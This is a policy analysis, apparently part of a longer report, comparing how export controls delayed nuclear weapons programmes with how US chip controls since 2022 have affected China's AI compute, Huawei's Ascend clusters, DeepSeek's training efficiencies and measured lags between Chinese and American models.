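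Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether controls can stop a programme than on whether they can slow one. A state could get past every current control and still be delayed by several years.

### Bad managers and slow governments

Jacques Hymans blames mismanagement for most of the slowness. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere with their scientists and undermine the professional habits a large project needs. Montgomery cites Hymans alongside other researchers who find that such regimes, apart from military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often but succeed less. Iraq's quarrelling enrichment teams and the feud between Pakistan's two laboratories fit this account.

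Bad management and export controls also worsen each other's effects. A well-run laboratory may be able to copy a part it cannot buy, while a badly run one waits for a smuggler and loses far more time. Nobody can therefore sensibly divide the lost years between the controls and the managers.

Governments also choose how fast to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Koch (2014) used statistical models of every known weapons programme to study decisions to speed up. Governments decided to speed up less often when they had weaker civilian control over the military, and more often when their nuclear agencies were more independent. Koch distinguishes the pace of a programme from the stage it has reached, because leaders change the pace in secret and the results may take years to appear. For example, Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and 1977 but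 did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1983.

In 1989 Pakistan's leaders slowed the programme. Koch explains that they thought they already had enough to deter an attack, and may also have wanted to reassure the United States. Someone who saw only the slower progress could easily have credited export controls. Volpe (2015) observes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that, over five decades, most states able to make fissile material for weapons have likewise put off building them or decided not to.

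### States that never began

Controls and sanctions may have their largest effect on governments that never start a weapons programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have worked well but that selection effects hide their success. After Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, according to Miller, states that depended heavily on the United States generally avoided starting a programme, while those with less to lose went ahead. Washington therefore imposed sanctions mainly on states that were unlikely to give in.

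Suppose ten governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. The threat of US sanctions deters eight, while the other two start programs and continue them after Washington imposes sanctions. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, although the threat deterred eight of the ten governments.

Selection bias also affects estimates of how long supplier denial delayed a state. If refusals persuade the weakest programmes to give up, the remaining programmes belong to states that were good at finding another route, and their average delay will understate the effect of denial. But suppliers also tend to refuse states that are poor, unstable or hostile. Some of those states would have been slow anyway, which makes denial look more effective than it was. Researchers do not know which error is larger.

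Miller's argument is difficult to test because a government that drops an idea early may leave no record of why. Several conditions must also hold for the threat of sanctions to deter a government. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) points out that the government must believe it can avoid sanctions by behaving well.

Sarkar and MacDonald, reviewing Miller's work for the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF), also thought Miller gave too little attention to the countries that supply nuclear technology. Coe, another ISSF reviewer, thought Miller neglected the Soviet Union, which had worked with the United States against proliferation. If the reviewers are right, some states that seemed to fear American sanctions may have held back because nobody would sell to them.

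All these researchers are trying to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. In New Frontiers' *Nuclear Threats* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog recalls that John F. Kennedy expected 15, 25 or even more nuclear states, whereas today there are nine. Herzog gives international policy a good share of the credit, and Bell (2023) describes a large body of research that credits American policy in particular. But the total could also be this low if Hymans is right that most rulers who want a bomb manage the work badly, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

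### When another supplier steps in

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the small number to how suppliers treat one another. When many suppliers compete for business, a buyer can play one off against another, and technology spreads. The great powers try to restrain this trade, and Gheorghe argues that they do so best when one of them dominates the world and worst when several powerful states are rivals. A state that was firmly refused in one decade might therefore have had a choice of sellers in another.

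It is hard to find a state that faced only denial. Brazil could not get enrichment technology from the United States, but West Germany sold it a weaker process. France stopped helping Pakistan and China stepped in, so any measure of Pakistan's progress after 1978 includes the effects of both the French withdrawal and the Chinese help.

In earlier research on suppliers, which he summarises in *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country with which they share an enemy. They are less likely to help if they are much more powerful than the recipient or if a superpower can put pressure on them. China and Pakistan both regarded India as a rival, so Pakistan had a better chance of replacing France as a supplier than a state that shared no enemy with a potential supplier.

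When members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted dual-use controls in 1992, they also agreed to tell each other about refused licences and not to undercut one another's refusals. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted suppliers to share more information. It favoured a shared computer network, which the United States was already testing, so that a buyer refused in one country could not simply try the next. Sharing information within the group did nothing about sellers outside it, including the "secondary" suppliers that worried Ellis, as well as Braun and Chyba.

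### What happens after a refusal

Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines the secondary effects of supply-side controls, meaning those beyond blocking a particular sale. These effects matter a great deal when a state switches routes. Iraq, for example, ran short of soft iron because it chose calutrons. No government had restricted the iron, so a count of refused exports would miss the resulting delay. Brazil's lost years on the jet nozzle similarly began with a Dutch veto on a different machine.

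Some secondary effects of controls help the buyer. Daniel Salisbury's chapter in *Atomic Backfires* (2025), edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, covers the underappreciated drawbacks of supply-side measures. According to Herzog's summary in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can encourage a state to make things at home, get better at smuggling and build closer ties with less scrupulous suppliers. Broad restrictions can also strengthen smuggling networks and push countries that might have worked with the United States towards Russia and China. Herzog adds in his New Frontiers interview that outsiders find it harder to see what a state is doing once it makes everything itself.

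Refusing to sell technology to a state can slow it at first but strengthen it later, and Iran's trouble buying high-strength steel may have had both effects. Researchers would probably have judged the controls on Iran more effective in 2011 than in 2021, when Iran's own industry had improved, though Iran might have developed much of that industry anyway.

*The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) criticises studies that score each policy as a success or a failure, because that method overlooks policies that make a state try harder. Petrovics instead estimated the risks and benefits of different policies separately. Some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of backfiring, and offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects.

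Petrovics also notes that a state often faces several policies at once. Between late 1976 and the summer of 1978 Pakistan lost its Canadian reactor fuel, American development aid and the French plant. It is very hard to say how much each loss contributed to what Pakistan did next.

### One programme, opposite answers

Pakistan's centrifuge programme shows how much an estimate of delay depends on the choice of counterfactual. Pakistan authorised its centrifuge laboratory in February 1975 and made weapons-grade uranium in early 1983. If suppliers had kept A. Q. Khan from stealing their centrifuge designs in the 1970s, the effect on the 1983 date would have depended on how Pakistan managed without them.

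| What Pakistan would have done | Evidence | Weapons-grade uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a comparable machine alone | Union Carbide's 1964 forecast of about two extra years for a country with some industry | Early 1985 |
| Built the simple centrifuge | Kemp's estimate of two years to develop it, against six for Khan's design | As early as 1979 |
| Failed to build a working plant | Libya's experience | Never by this route |

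Union Carbide estimated that successful secrecy would have delayed Pakistan's bomb by about two years, but Kemp estimated that it could have led to a bomb as much as four years sooner, because Pakistani engineers would not have spent years on a machine that was too difficult for them.

Montgomery favours the second view. He writes that the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had planned a simpler centrifuge, and that switching to Khan's design forced it to change all its enrichment plans. But he relies on Ahmed, whose uncle ran the commission and who may overstate the merits of the plan that lost. The 1979 date also does not account for the larger number of simple machines that Pakistan would have had to build and run. Pakistan was short of engineers and managers, so it probably would have taken longer than Kemp's average. A modest delay seems more likely than a gain of four years, but a contractor's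 forecast made 11 years before the project began is not strong evidence either.

Montgomery extends the argument to Khan's customers and calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation. The design was hard to copy, and intelligence agencies could follow the trade because all the buyers needed the same parts. Khan's help also did not speed up North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium. Montgomery had already argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) that Iran, Libya and North Korea were less advanced than many people feared.

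That judgement was fair in 2005, but Iran has since installed almost 22,000 centrifuges, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, and North Korea has built more enrichment plants. Khan's designs may have slowed both countries for years, but it is hard to call the outcome a success.

### Where the studies agree

The Office of Technology Assessment supported export controls and Kemp thinks governments rely on them too much, but both accept that controls cannot completely prevent a state from getting the bomb. Kroenig and Montgomery disagree about how much foreign help achieves, but both stress experience. Kroenig counts learning from another country's scientists among the main benefits of help, and Montgomery thinks Khan's customers did badly partly because they received parts and drawings without that experience. This fits the histories of Iraq and Libya, which bought much equipment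 that their engineers could not get to work.

Researchers also broadly agree that a refusal has little effect if another supplier steps in, and that it sets back a state with weak industry or bad management more than a capable one. But they have not settled on how many years a typical refusal delays a program. Kemp's comparison of six years with two is one of the few direct estimates of time, and it concerns a state that obtained a secret design, not one that suppliers successfully refused.

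## Older and weaker AI chips in China, 2022 to 2026

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of calculation, or compute, most of it done on specialised chips from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the best of these chips to China. Chinese companies have since relied heavily on slower Nvidia chips and on chips from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei makes up for its chips' lower speed by joining hundreds of them together, much as Iran made up for the low output of its aluminium centrifuges by linking many of them.

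### What the United States and its partners withheld

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American chip export controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The most important machine for making advanced chips is an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography system, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Netherlands had kept these systems out of China since 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a description of the American chip rules as the "beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

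The United States tightened its chip export rules in October 2023, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A year later it loosened them. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.

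The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Under it, officials reviewed applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A seller could ship to China no more than half as many of these chips as it shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test them first.

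In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

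As of early December 2026, Washington by default refuses any chip better than the H200 and may approve the H200 itself. But Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) mentions bills on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and on tracking chips after sale.

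### Slower chips for the Chinese market

American rules rank chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The 2022 rule restricted chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

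Nvidia's A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, did AI calculations as fast as the original A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. Slow links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can work around part of the problem. The chip controls therefore probably did fairly little harm to Chinese AI companies in the first year. The October 2023 rule restricted chips regardless of link speed, which ended sales of both versions.

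Nvidia then designed the H20, which had faster memory than the H100, its best chip at the time, but only about a seventh of the calculating speed. This made the H20 poor for training models, but it was good for answering users' questions, because running a finished model often depends more on memory than on calculation. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, by which time Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

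The scores below follow from the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Score | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | Nvidia designed it for China; the US blocked it for some months in 2025 |
| Nvidia A800 | about 5,000 | On sale until the October 2023 rule |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | Chinese product |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | On sale until the October 2023 rule |
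| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | US considers licences case by case |
| Nvidia Blackwell (as used in the GB200 rack) | about 40,000 | US presumes refusal |

The January 2026 rule set its limit at a score of 21,000. The United States was thus willing to sell China a chip somewhat better than Huawei's, but not one about three times as fast. The November rule on data centres applies above a combined score of 12 million, equal to only about 300 Blackwell chips.

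### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. Its rated speed was 256 trillion operations a second, about twice that of Nvidia's best chip at the time. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, made it. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, as part of an earlier campaign against the company, and Huawei had to turn to a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC.

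Huawei began designing its Ascend AI chips before the 2022 controls, so the controls did not cause the project, though people usually credit them with it. Pakistan's centrifuge project also began before the refusal usually credited with causing it. The 2020 rule did force Huawei to switch to a manufacturer with worse equipment.

Lithography prints circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has only the older deep ultraviolet machines, whose shortest wavelength is 193 nanometres, so it prints its finest layers in several passes. Extra passes take up machine time, and each one can introduce defects. If a chip needed 50 extra steps and each step spoiled 1 percent of the chips, only about 60 percent would survive (0.99^50). A factory without EUV therefore tends to get fewer good chips from the same equipment.

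SMIC got further than many people expected. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a "7-nanometre" chip made by SMIC, a class of chip that TSMC had begun mass-producing in 2018.

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests* describes it as on a par with Nvidia's H100, though it is about four-fifths as fast by the published figures. By then Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips, which were more than three times as fast as the 910C.

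On paper, Huawei's chips went from twice as fast as Nvidia's to less than a third as fast in about six years. Nvidia would have improved quickly whatever happened to Huawei, and paper speeds don't measure software, in which Nvidia has long been ahead. But the manufacturing technology used for Huawei's chips stayed at roughly the same level for those six years, while Nvidia's improved. This is good evidence that losing access to TSMC and being unable to buy EUV machines hurt the quality of Chinese chips.

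### 384 chips against 72

Huawei responded by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, shown publicly in 2025, connects 48 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). The figures below compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The totals come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and dividing them gives the figures per chip and per kilowatt. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

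| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Performance | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Performance per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.31 |
| Performance per kW | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops | 0.43 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives slightly worse figures for Huawei, with 4.1 times the total power and 2.5 times the power per calculation.

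Matching one Nvidia rack exactly would take 230 Ascend chips and about 335 kW. Running the extra 190 kW all year would use about 1.7 million kWh, which at 8 cents per kWh would cost about $130,000. Either system costs millions of dollars to buy, so the added electricity cost is small by comparison. TechSpot notes that China has been expanding its power supply aggressively. The energy penalty is also far milder than that of enriching uranium by diffusion instead of by centrifuge.

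Ansari notes that the controls are based on the assumption that a restricted buyer can't reach the same computing power by combining weaker chips, although nothing in them prevents it. CloudMatrix shows that this assumption was wrong, at least for peak performance. Real performance is below peak on any system, and probably falls further when the work is spread over five times as many chips. Two technical papers on the system, the one on Huawei Cloud and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), are about running finished models, so they are weaker evidence that CloudMatrix is good for training new ones.

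Huawei has since relied even more on combining large numbers of chips. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, due in late 2026, with 8,192 new Ascend chips and a speed of about 8,000 petaflops in lower-precision 8-bit calculations. A GB200 rack does about 360 petaflops at that precision, so one Atlas 950 would match about 22 Nvidia racks, or 1,600 Blackwell chips. Each new Ascend would be about a fifth as fast as a Blackwell, a worse ratio than the 910C's. Nvidia also planned to start selling Blackwell's successor in 2026.

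### Chips in the time formula

The formula for the time to reach a goal also applies to AI, where the machines are chips and the quantity is the computation needed to train a model.

Suppose a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train and both kinds of chip achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would finish in about 116 days. The same number of Ascend 910Cs would take about 370 days, more than eight months longer. A cluster of 320,000 Ascends would finish as quickly as the Blackwells, and the developer's only added expense would be the extra chips and power.

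That holds for a fixed goal, but the leading AI companies keep raising the amount of compute they use. Ansari cites an estimate that it has doubled about every six months. A country that always has a smaller amount of compute will therefore reach each level later:

delay ≈ 6 months × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A country with a fifth of the leader's compute would be about 14 months behind, and one with a tenth about 20 months. The formula assumes that the country and the leader use equally efficient training methods. Better methods, like those the Chinese company DeepSeek became known for, reduce the computation needed and shorten the delay.

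### How many chips China can make

Chinese companies can buy 320,000 Ascends for one cluster only if Huawei can make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as working, and Huawei might not meet its plan.

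American companies are building single sites that will draw a gigawatt (GW) or more. One gigawatt would power GB200 racks holding nearly 500,000 Blackwell chips. Matching them would take about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which Huawei would need eight years to produce at Kessler's figure and more than two and a half years at its own planned rate. The Ascends would need about 2.3 GW. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, so it could supply the power far more easily than the chips.

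Even the output figures may overstate what Chinese factories can make. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei despite the ban. These would be enough for about a million 910Cs, so some of Huawei's early production is weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

Memory may be a tighter limit. The 230 Ascends that match an Nvidia rack carry about 29 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than twice as much as the rack does. Using more chips therefore requires more of a part that the United States restricts and that is scarce everywhere, according to ABC News. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, would produce enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. If so, Huawei could meet its target only by drawing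 on stockpiles or other sources of memory. Huawei has also announced its own memory for the new Ascends.

As a result, China has a modest share of the world's AI compute. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 percent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI clusters. By that estimate, China would have a fifth of the American total, the ratio that produces the 14-month delay in the example above.

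Even without export controls, China would probably still have less compute than the United States, because American companies spend far more. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, had promised about $53 billion over three years.

China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them in any one cluster, but it can't yet make enough chips or memory to do this across its whole industry. Similarly, Iraq's calutron plant had plenty of electricity but far too few separators. Huawei is in a better position because its chips work reliably and its output has been growing quickly.

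### Do the controls hold China back or build up its industry?

Some of the best evidence that the controls limit China's access to AI chips comes from Chinese buyers. Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. Ten Chinese companies also had American approval to buy H200s in 2026, when Huawei's chips were already on the market.

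The shortage would have been worse without smuggling and rented compute abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smuggling was likely (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which would be several times the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

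Huang has long argued that the controls are a mistake. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He has an interest in selling there, but others make a similar case. In an investment column, *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the restrictions may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a market opening that subsidies never could.

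The export controls seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese customers more than that of the Chinese government, which had been subsidising a domestic chip industry since at least 2014. China's big internet companies went on buying from Nvidia for as long as they could. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System to rival Nvidia’s most advanced AI* (2025) links the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 to those companies' new preference for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

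Some of China's current chip shortage results from its own policy. Reuters reports that by late 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, although several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the H200's published speed, the chips in Hong Kong could do as much computing as 760,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei had planned to make that year.

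Reuters describes the restriction as an effort to depend less on American technology. South Africa's government reasoned similarly in the 1960s, when it set out to enrich uranium even though the United States was still supplying its fuel. Beijing had more cause for concern, because about once a year Washington had changed the rules on which Nvidia chips China could buy. Beijing appears willing to give up some AI progress now to guarantee Huawei a market.

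The controls gave Huawei a guaranteed market, but they also cut it off from TSMC, its best manufacturer, and from much of its memory supply, and they kept it from getting EUV machines. Without the controls, Huawei would have faced stronger competition from Nvidia but could have kept using TSMC, and its chips would very likely be better. The argument that the controls help Chinese industry therefore depends mostly on whether, and how soon, the extra sales lead to Chinese replacements for the missing equipment.

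EUV is the hardest of these to replace. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to machines that produced commercial chips. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

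## Training AI with less compute, 2023 to 2026

Besides linking more chips together, a Chinese developer can make up for weak hardware by training its models with fewer calculations. In the formula for the time to a goal, extra chips increase the number of machines, while a better training method reduces the amount of work. Nuclear programmes could do little to reduce the work, because physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium for any given feed and waste. Nobody knows the minimum compute needed for a good AI model.

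The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for such savings. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 with slowed links. That is about an eighth as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

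### How DeepSeek saved compute

A language model has a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, and processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest kind of model, every parameter is used for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, eight of which are used for each token, plus one more expert that processes every token. Using all the parameters for every token would take about 18 times as many calculations, but the real benefit is smaller than that because a model that used them all would probably learn more from the same text.

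The design works badly if the model keeps picking the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others are then mostly idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek's software checks the load after every training step and slightly lowers the ranking of the busy experts.

DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic. Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one very large number can force the computer to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek limited this problem by splitting the numbers into small groups and giving each group its own scale, so that a large number affects only its own group. It kept higher precision for the most sensitive calculations. In trials with two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the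 error with 16-bit numbers.

While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. For long texts, this record can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek stores a compressed version that is up to 93.3 percent smaller, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. This helps mostly when people use the model, and less during training. DeepSeek's next generation of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also merges the records of neighbouring tokens. For a text of a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

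The experts are spread across many chips, which must constantly send each other data. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculation itself, so chips that waited for the data would be idle half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip processes one batch of data while another is in transit. The links between servers carry less than a third as much data per second as those inside a server, so DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It reported that communication then added almost no time.

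### What the cost figure leaves out

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour and calculated that the training cost $5.576 million, which many people mistook for the whole cost of the model.

DeepSeek warned that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. That earlier work usually costs more than the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on final training runs. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from R1, another DeepSeek model. The last stage of V3's training took only 5,000 chip-hours, which almost certainly doesn't include developing R1.

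The final run still used little compute by the standards of two years earlier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. An updated V3 from March 2025 scored clearly higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines results from many tests.

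### Reaching a fixed level later

Suppose a leading lab trains a model today with 100 units of compute, and a rival has only 25. If better methods halve the compute needed to match that model every year, the rival will need 50 units after one year and 25 after two. It can then match the model without buying more chips. The earlier formula for the delay still works, with this halving time in place of the six months in which the leaders' compute doubles.

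The one-year halving time is only an illustration. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, the lab with a quarter of the compute would be 16 months late. The sixfold reduction in compute from GPT-4 to V3 over two years gives a similar rate, a halving about every nine months, and V3 was also the better model. But this is only one comparison, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute.

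The compute needed for training may not fall at the same rate for every lab. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important advances bring different gains at small and large scale. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves more compute as training runs grow. A lab with few chips may therefore benefit less from progress than the average rate suggests.

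### When the leader uses the same methods

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company with far more chips can use them too. This is Epoch AI's main argument against the idea that Chinese companies can catch up through efficiency. If a technique helps both sides equally, a company with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

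Epoch AI doubts that a lab with little compute will catch up by inventing better methods faster than its rivals. Richer labs can test more ideas and pay more for researchers, and they have produced many of the biggest advances, including the first reasoning models. Copying rivals' methods helps and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But richer labs can copy ideas too, and a new training run takes months, during which the leader keeps improving.

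The objection is right about the gap in compute, but shared progress does shorten the delay. The earlier estimate of 14 months for a country with a fifth of the leader's compute assumed that compute doubles every six months and methods do not improve. If better methods also halve the compute everyone needs every eight months, effective compute doubles about every 3.4 months, and the same fivefold gap means a delay of about eight months. The follower is still as far behind in capability, but it reaches each level sooner because everyone is progressing faster.

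### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Eight months is close to several measured lags, though both rates in that calculation are uncertain and the match may be luck. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, in April. It later examined a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI has also tracked open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these models are Chinese.

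| Models | Period | Lag behind the leaders | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months, on reasoning tests | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

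The estimates for V4 differ largely because they use different tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, CAISI found V4 about level with American models that were two months old. V4 scored 90 percent on a well-known public science test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model for public tests, even without meaning to. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls and might prefer to find a large gap. But CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results.

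The same problem affects the small percentages in the news. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are differences in test scores, which shrink when the tests become too easy. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those scores are almost useless for judging which model is better.

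How Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released on 16 July 2026, compared with the best American models depended heavily on the test. On Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved full code execution in 41 tasks against part of a web browser, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed at an overall lag of about six months, which was shorter than before, but thought that AI was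 now progressing more each month.

The lag also varies with the timing of releases. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 stood at 147. Later that year Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. The gap therefore grew from about 2 points in July to about 9 in December, so China appeared to have nearly caught up in the summer but to be falling behind by the end of the year.

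### Learning from stronger models

Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice usually called distillation. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude.

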